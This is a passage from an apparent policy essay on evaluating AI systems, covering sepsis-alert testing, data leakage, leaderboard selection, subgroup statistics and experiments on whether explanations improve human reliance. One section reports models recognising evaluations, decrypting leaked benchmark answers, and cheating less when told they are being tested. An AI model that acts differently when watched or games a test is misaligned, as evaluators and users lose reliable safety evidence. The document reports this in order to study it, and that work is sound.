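The same study shows why an AUC can't replace local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Even with thresholds set locally, 74% to 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis.

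Two further choices made the results look better than a doctor might expect. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The main AUC also treats each hospital stay as one case. At Emory it was 0.90, but it was 0.76 when the researchers judged every 15-minute score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for lacking a comprehensive approach to this kind of testing.

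Monitoring after release should catch a model that gets worse as patients or practices change, but people react to the model, and their reactions can distort the results. The four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant change. But they acknowledge that the general problem has no standard solution.

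Similarly, if officials at a benefits agency look for fraud only in flagged claims, they will never find the fraud in the others, and the detector will appear to miss almost nothing. The agency can get a fairer estimate of how much fraud the detector misses by having officials also read a random sample of unflagged claims.

### Information that leaks into the test

Data leakage occurs when a model has access during training or testing to information it would not have in real use. Suppose a developer tests a skin-cancer detector on 1,000 photographs, and 300 of them show patients whose other photographs were in the training data. If the detector classifies 99% of those 300 correctly but only 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 86%, but a clinic that sees only new patients would get 80%.

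Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) examines the problem in scientific research. It distinguishes this concern from computational reproducibility, which is whether others can get the same results from the same code and data. The distinction matters for mandates because anyone who reran the skin-cancer test on the same photographs would get 86% again. Outsiders can find the leak only by inspecting how the developer divided the data or by testing the detector on new cases.

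The original sepsis model had a related fault. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Wong and colleagues give this as one likely reason outside tests disagreed with Epic's. Michigan partly corrected for this by discarding scores from after a clinician had acted, so that repeating what the doctor had already concluded did not count toward the model's measured performance.

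One way to prevent leakage is to put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, suggest this for melanoma detectors because it better reflects performance on new patients. They warn that it also makes the test set harder to balance for characteristics that vary from image to image.

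A test that was secure at first may not stay secure when language models have internet access. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Answers to such benchmarks leak into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Test-makers can keep some questions private, but outsiders then can't check those questions for mistakes.

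### Reporting the best of many results

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by having people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of preferred providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the rating scale that such leaderboards commonly use, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the other model. Tests on the real Arena confirmed that providers can gain an advantage by entering multiple versions, even identical ones.

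When a company tests several versions of a tool, one can score higher than the others by chance alone. Suppose a company has ten versions of a hiring tool, each right 80% of the time, and tests each on a different sample of 100 applications. The results will typically vary by about four percentage points either side of 80%, and the best of the ten will average about 86%. If the company publishes that result, it reports a real test accurately, but an employer who buys the tool should still expect it to be right 80% of the time.

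Testing the chosen version again on new applications removes this bonus, because the second result will average 80% however lucky the first was. A rule could also require companies to disclose every version they tested, which would let buyers judge how much of the best score might be due to luck. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to declare the accuracy it tested for, but not how many tests it ran before getting that result.

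### Groups too small to measure

Reporting by subgroup helps only if the test includes enough people from each group. If a tool correctly identifies 36 of 40 ill patients from one ethnic group, its measured sensitivity for that group is 90%. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests, shows how uncertain this is. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

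[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share (0.9), n is the number of cases (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the tool may be missing anywhere from one ill patient in 25 to nearly one in four. With 360 correct out of 400, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%.

A small sample can still reveal a large gap between two groups, although it can't establish that they receive equal treatment. In the earlier example, the hospital's screening tool found 144 of 150 ill patients in the larger group and 36 of 50 in the smaller. The intervals, 92% to 98% and 58% to 83%, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

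This limits how much the reassuring results for the new sepsis model show. Wong and colleagues audited it by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they expected from each group's sepsis rate. But Michigan's data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis, and with that few cases, a measured sensitivity of about 60% has an interval of roughly 42% to 74%. Pooling all four health systems would raise the number of such patients to 198 and narrow the interval to between 53% and 67%, though that would mix hospitals where the model performs quite differently.

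The shortage is worse for combinations of characteristics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients and still contain too few Black women. Developers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data and recalculating the metric each time. Bootstrapping doesn't help if the test data are unrepresentative, since every new sample comes from the same patients.

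### Which errors matter most

Even a large, representative test does not settle which errors the published metric should penalise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues start with a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. An app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about the same.

Suppose two apps examine the same 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. One app finds 18 of the melanomas but raises 500 false alarms, while the other finds 12 and raises 50.

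| | Cautious app | Sparing app |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| F1 score | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The sparing app has higher accuracy and F1, and the cautious app has higher sensitivity. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. If that number is U, the total harm is 2U + 500 for the cautious app and 8U + 50 for the sparing one. The cautious app does less harm if U is above 75.

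No test can determine U, because it depends on how to weigh a possible death against other patients' anxiety and doctors' time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people would object to comparing these on one scale at all. Combined scores such as F1 also contain a weighting, but one that is hard for a reader to recover, so a provider could settle a moral question by choosing a formula, perhaps without noticing.

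They recommend that providers report the metrics separately and document the value judgements behind them. The AI Act requires part of this, since the technical documentation must justify the choice of metrics, but it does not specify what counts as a good justification. The European Commission has told the standards bodies that "accuracy" in the Act means the ability to perform the intended task, not the statistic of that name, which should help a regulator who wants to reject the 99.8% figure. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. They offer no evidence yet that documenting those choices changes them. A more modest argument for separate figures is that a dermatologist who sees all four counts can apply her own value of U.

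### Calibration against equal error rates

A similar choice arises between groups. Suppose a court uses a tool that rates each defendant's risk of re-arrest as either 10% or 60%, and the ratings are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. Later, 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B are re-arrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 60% | 200, of whom 120 re-arrested | 600, of whom 360 re-arrested |
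| Rated 10% | 800, of whom 80 re-arrested | 400, of whom 40 re-arrested |
| Sensitivity of the 60% rating | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

A rating of 60% means the same thing in both groups, which is what a judge wants. But a person who will not be re-arrested is four times as likely to get the high rating in Group B as in Group A, which a defendant in Group B has good reason to call unfair.

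Better engineering would not generally remove the conflict. If r is the share of a group who are re-arrested, and PPV is the positive predictive value of the high rating, then:

false positive rate = sensitivity × r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

When PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups but r differs, the false positive rates must differ, except in cases of little practical use, such as a tool that never makes a false accusation. The court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but would then treat two people with the same stated risk differently.

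Reporting by subgroup reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it. A provider that can choose which fairness figure to publish can truthfully present the tool as equally calibrated, even though it wrongly labels far more people in Group B. Requiring both figures at least prevents the provider from hiding that choice. The court also has to ask where the 20% and 40% came from. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, more of its members will be re-arrested for the same behaviour, and a tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will overstate their relative risk of offending.

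### Consistency in general-purpose models

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how consistently a model performs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models on each question repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers, averaged 85.8%.

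Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. If errors were random, a model with Astra's single-try accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. Astra did better because its errors clustered on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A deployer can find such errors by testing each question once. But across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, where a single test can easily miss the errors.

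Testing one wording is not enough either. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed on only one. An employer who checks that a hiring tool handles one CV correctly therefore can't assume it will handle a nearly identical CV correctly.

The benchmark probably makes models look less reliable on everyday tasks than they are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original questions right. But the results show that an employer should ask for repeated tests as well as an average.

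Giving models more time to reason helps with some of these errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the stricter score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, and misperceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. An agency using such a model to read scanned childcare invoices would gain little by paying for more reasoning. It would do better to have the model read each invoice several times and send those with conflicting readings to an official, though this would not catch a mistake the model makes every time.

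### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour also assumes that the system behaves the same way outside the test. Language models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by cheema, cites Anthropic's own figures from an automated audit. In 43% of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The author objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

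*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and measured this effect in a single environment, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks. If the pattern is general, published safety scores would overstate how safely the newer model behaves in use.

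Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A regulator therefore can't correct published scores by subtracting a standard amount, since the scores may be too high or too low.

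Hsu and Arnesen propose measuring the gap directly by comparing test results with behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has begun to do. This is the language-model equivalent of monitoring a medical tool after release, and it is too new for anyone to know how well it works. AISI describes a common way of monitoring models in use, in which a second AI system reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning, but AISI's tests suggest that this is becoming harder. Comparing tests with real use also requires records of what customers do with a model. The provider usually has far more of these than any one deployer, so an employer or a hospital would depend on the provider for this measurement too, unless the law gave an outside body access to the records.

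## Experiments on people who are given explanations

An explanation helps a nurse or loan officer only if it improves what they do with the system's output. To test whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to see the output either alone or with an explanation, then compare their decisions. In most of these experiments, explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the system but hardly better at noticing when it was wrong. Explanations helped most when they made checking an answer much easier than working it out.

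Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong output and underreliance when they reject a correct one. An explanation that only makes people more trusting reduces underreliance and increases overreliance, and it can still improve overall accuracy. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of 100, and people follow 85% of its answers, whether right or wrong. If an explanation raises that to 90%, they accept four more correct answers and one more wrong one. They make three fewer mistakes but are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Judging an explanation therefore requires looking at what people did when the system was wrong, as well as at overall accuracy.

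### Models that people can read

Supporters of interpretable models expect people who can follow a model's calculation to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Every group saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

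The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who guessed each of their model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could read the two-feature model guessed best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On average, every group would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that weight on their screens corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

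A repeat with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. With the message, people who had the readable model did about as well as people who had the hidden one, but without it the readable model again led to worse estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people occupied with the weights fail to notice that the apartment is unusual.

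The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. The researchers also point out that they themselves had used the model's weights to design an apartment that would fool it. A readable model may therefore help an auditor looking for weaknesses even if it doesn't help someone pricing one apartment after another.

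### Agreement with right and wrong advice

In some earlier studies that had seemed more favourable to explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one, people working alone spotted fake reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and they would have done better still by always copying it.

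Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%, not significantly different from 89%. On the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved results, but explanations again added no significant further benefit.

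This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the same explanations made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about five percentage points more accurate on book reviews, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious and participants had learned to distrust it. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could have missed a small overall benefit.

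Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured more directly whether explanations change people's minds. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Half also saw highlights on the words that LIME had picked out as important to the AI's decision. The table covers only the cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

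| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% |

People without explanations switched to the advice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. People with explanations switched to correct advice more often than those without (p = 0.05, at the edge of statistical significance). They also switched to wrong advice slightly more often, but that difference was well within chance. These results mildly favor explanations, although final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (53.9% without explanations, 56.3% with them).

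Buijsman uses the participants without explanations as an example of people who ignored an AI far more accurate than themselves. But the 86% accuracy he cites is the AI's general score. Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while these participants were right on 55.5% before seeing any advice, so they had little reason to defer to it. Buijsman also says they kept their first answer 72% of the time, but that figure covers only the cases in which their answer was correct and the AI was wrong, so it measures good judgement rather than stubbornness.

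### Clinicians with a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this review protects patients. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

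Clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Anyone who could interpret these heat maps could therefore see the model's fault.

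| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a change that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left about 4 points of the loss. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to infer that the model is guessing from age, and then still has to find the right diagnosis.

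A smaller study of specialists had a similar result when the model was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw highlighted regions, but the added gain from the highlighting was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

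More favourable medical results should be checked against the cases the clinicians saw. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, so a clinician who believed all of it would have scored perfectly. A better test includes some wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did, or some wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested wrong explanations by shuffling how much each feature was shown as contributing to the recommended dose, without telling the doctors. It did this for only ten cases, too few to estimate reliably how often doctors would notice.

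### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggest that people overrely on AI partly because checking it is not worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer pays 50 cents. Someone who checks every answer and corrects every error earns an average of 10 cents more per question than someone who never checks. They will reasonably stop checking if the extra 10 cents doesn't seem worth the effort. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier, and many explanations take about as long to examine as the original problem.

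They tested this with mazes in five studies with a total of 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which measured 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size takes a lot of searching, while checking the suggestion only requires following the highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall.

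The other studies varied the remaining parts of the calculation. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants had to trace it themselves. Explanations reduced overreliance less when they took more effort to use. When a correct answer paid more, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Participants also valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

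*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and others, reports similar results from two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The experiments tested whether a partial explanation would make people think harder by leaving some of the work to them. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People who enjoy demanding mental tasks benefited most, so some users may gain little even when the average improves.

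Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such measures reduced overreliance, while ordinary explanations apparently did not. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the measures also made people reject more correct advice, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that asks its customers which explanations they prefer could easily pick the less effective ones.

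Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because a wrong path visibly breaks a rule, and few decisions about people can be checked so clearly. If a bank's staff learn that debt added 0.275 to an applicant's estimated risk of default, they have no simple way to check whether it should have. But an official who learns that a parent claimed for 60 hours of childcare while the agency has 40 on record can check the invoice. The maze results suggest that the second kind of explanation would help people catch more mistakes, although these experiments tested neither.

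### Written explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope of reducing underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance.

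An experiment by Spatola (2024), which Buijsman describes, is more encouraging, because explanations appear to have kept people more alert. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to after it began to make more mistakes. The more people had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did once it deteriorated.

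That result could also reflect general caution rather than alertness to errors. People who rely less on a chatbot are better protected when it gets worse, whether or not they can tell which answers are wrong, but they also reject good answers while it is still accurate. To tell the two explanations apart, a study has to compare how people treat right and wrong answers under each condition.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) made that comparison. It tested AI advice based on several types of input, which participants saw either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for broken-down advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against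 taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. The gain looks similar to the example of the 80% accurate system, in which people make fewer mistakes just by agreeing more.

In the 2026 study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants saw both the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence. People who used the explanations more in their decisions reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. These were correlations, and the one for explanations was small (r = 0.26). Reading the evidence may make people more critical, or critical people may be more likely to read it.

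### Whether understanding would help

Pooled experiments have not shown a general benefit from explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations. A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, and found that the combination did worse on average.

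However, an average near zero can hide large differences. Schemmer and colleagues listed ten earlier results from five studies on explanations and appropriate reliance, of which three were positive, three were negative and four showed no effect. Feature attribution for single outputs appeared in all three categories. The kind of explanation alone therefore does not determine whether it helps, and a law that only required feature attribution would not reliably produce any particular result.

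Buijsman blames the null results on poor explanations, which left people no better at predicting the system's outputs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) mention poorly designed explanations and cognitive overload among the possible reasons for failure. If poor explanations are the cause, better ones should lead to better decisions.

The apartment experiments are a good test of his argument because the explanation met his own standard. People who could read the two-feature model were clearly better at predicting its output. In a pilot for the third experiment, the estimates they made before seeing the model's predictions also moved closer to those predictions, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. Yet they followed the model's good predictions no more closely than other people did, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting its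 large error. When a message pointed out the strange number of bathrooms, they were no longer worse at correcting the error, but they weren't significantly better either.

Buijsman could reply that predicting a model's output is different from knowing when the model will fail. To see that the third bathroom adds little to the price, a person has to know about apartments as well as about the model. The reply is fair, but it implies that understanding the system is not enough, and that an explanation may not help someone who lacks knowledge of the subject.

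The experiments with positive results also support Buijsman less than they appear to. A highlighted path lets people see whether the suggested exit is right, but it does not show how the AI searched the maze, so people can check the answer without understanding the system. Better explanations were not enough either when Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlighted words with phrases chosen by a person and found no significant improvement. Buijsman is right that the null results do not prove explanations useless. But the best evidence so far favours explanations that help people check the answer, which is closer to Scott Robbins's view that an explanation should concern the decision and not the system that made it.

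### What reliance experiments leave out

Most of the participants in these studies were online workers paid a few dollars for unfamiliar tasks with no consequences for anyone. Professionals know more and have more at stake, but they have less time for each case. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have tested measures to encourage critical thinking mostly in single sessions. An official who reads explanations carefully for twenty minutes in an experiment may skip them after six months in which the system's flags were mostly correct.

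Studies are also hard to compare because they measure appropriate reliance differently. Some count every case in which a person ends up agreeing with correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person had already given the same answer, since nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main approaches in the literature and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields.

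A larger gap is that none of these experiments asks someone who has been refused a loan or benefit to contest the decision. They all study people who use an AI's output to make a judgement. A refused applicant already disagrees with the system and is looking for a mistake she can prove, rather than deciding how far to trust it. An explanation that fails to improve an official's judgement could still show her which fact to dispute. One experiment listed by Schemmer and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, but it does not settle whether a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan at £45,000" would help a refused applicant.

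People's opinions of explanations don't settle the question either. In an experiment described in the review of medical imaging, 118 people without medical training each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction. But an applicant could be satisfied with an explanation and still not notice that the bank had recorded the wrong salary.

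A more direct experiment would give participants a refused claim and a file of supporting documents, with an error planted in half of the files. Some participants would receive the reasons for the refusal, some the system's error rate, some both and some neither. Researchers could count how many people found the planted error and appealed successfully, and how many with a correct file appealed and lost.

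## Experiments on people who are given accuracy figures

People follow an AI system more often when they learn that it did well in tests. This improves their decisions if the system is better at the task than they are. But they can't use an overall figure to tell which outputs are wrong. A probability for each output can help, and people in experiments adjusted their trust to it. Their decisions still didn't improve, probably because they could seldom do better than the system when it was unsure.

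### Stated accuracy and experience of the system

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about a person and their date, including how the person had rated the date's attractiveness and sincerity, and guessed whether the person wanted to meet the date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

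The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy and told each of the others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated figure differed. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models, one for each accuracy level, that made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

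According to Buijsman, participants agreed with the model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. The gap is small partly because the figures include the many cases where people had already reached the model's answer on their own. Stated accuracy explained about 4% of the variation in agreement, and about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. People told 60% or 70% behaved much like people given no figure, and 90% had about the same effect as 95%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

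After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. Agreement with the model then rose in every group, even among people who had expected 95%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had scored at least as high as the model, and Yin and colleagues think people trusted it more because it had scored higher than they had. The stated figure still had an effect, but now explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement.

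Two further experiments varied the score that people saw the model get halfway through. In one, 757 participants were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. Which figure they were told no longer made a significant difference once they had seen the model get only 55% right, but it still did if they had seen a perfect score. In the other, 1,042 participants were told 50% or 90% and then saw a score of 55%, 80% or 100%. Both the stated accuracy and the observed score affected how often they followed the model afterwards. A stated accuracy can therefore still influence people after they see the model perform differently, if the stated figures being compared are far enough apart.

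It is reassuring that people revise their trust, since a published figure may not hold for a new group of patients or applicants. But 20 cases are a weak test, because a model that is right 80% of the time will typically get 14 to 18 of them right. The participants also received an exact score after a few minutes, which rarely happens at work. An employer may never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so its staff may have little except the provider's figure to judge the model by.

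### Confidence scores compared with explanations

These experiments measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they knew when to follow it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether information about each case would help people know when to do so. Participants looked at eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, each time choosing between their own prediction and the model's.

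Half of the 72 participants in the first experiment also saw the model's confidence, shown as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. Participants who saw them switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. Without the scores, people trusted the model about equally in easy and hard cases. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide, without seeing the model's prediction first, whether to hand the case to it.

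In the second experiment, nine new participants instead saw explanations in the form of bar charts of SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues had expected weak or conflicting bars to warn people that the model was unsure. But these participants switched to the model's prediction no more often in high-confidence cases than in low-confidence ones, and the same was true of people who saw only the prediction. Confidence scores therefore improved trust calibration, the match between people's trust and the model's reliability, but explanations did not.

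Neither improved final decisions. To see why, suppose a well-calibrated system is 95% confident in 50 cases and 65% confident in another 50, so it is right 80% of the time overall. An official follows it in the first 50 cases and decides the rest herself. If she is right in 75% of those, overall accuracy rises to 85%, but if she is right in only 55%, it falls to 75%. In the census task, people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Some participants knew the person's marital status when the model did not, but this made no significant difference to how often they relied on the model.

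The direct comparison had only three groups of nine people, and the explanation group took part in a separate experiment, so chance or differences between the groups could have affected the result. The result does fit the larger study by Bansal and colleagues, in which adding explanations did not significantly help people who already saw the AI's confidence.

A language model's wording can convey how confident it is in its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well 301 people could judge such answers. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

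The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted the answers with long explanations most, but were no better at telling which of them were right than they were with the other answers. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

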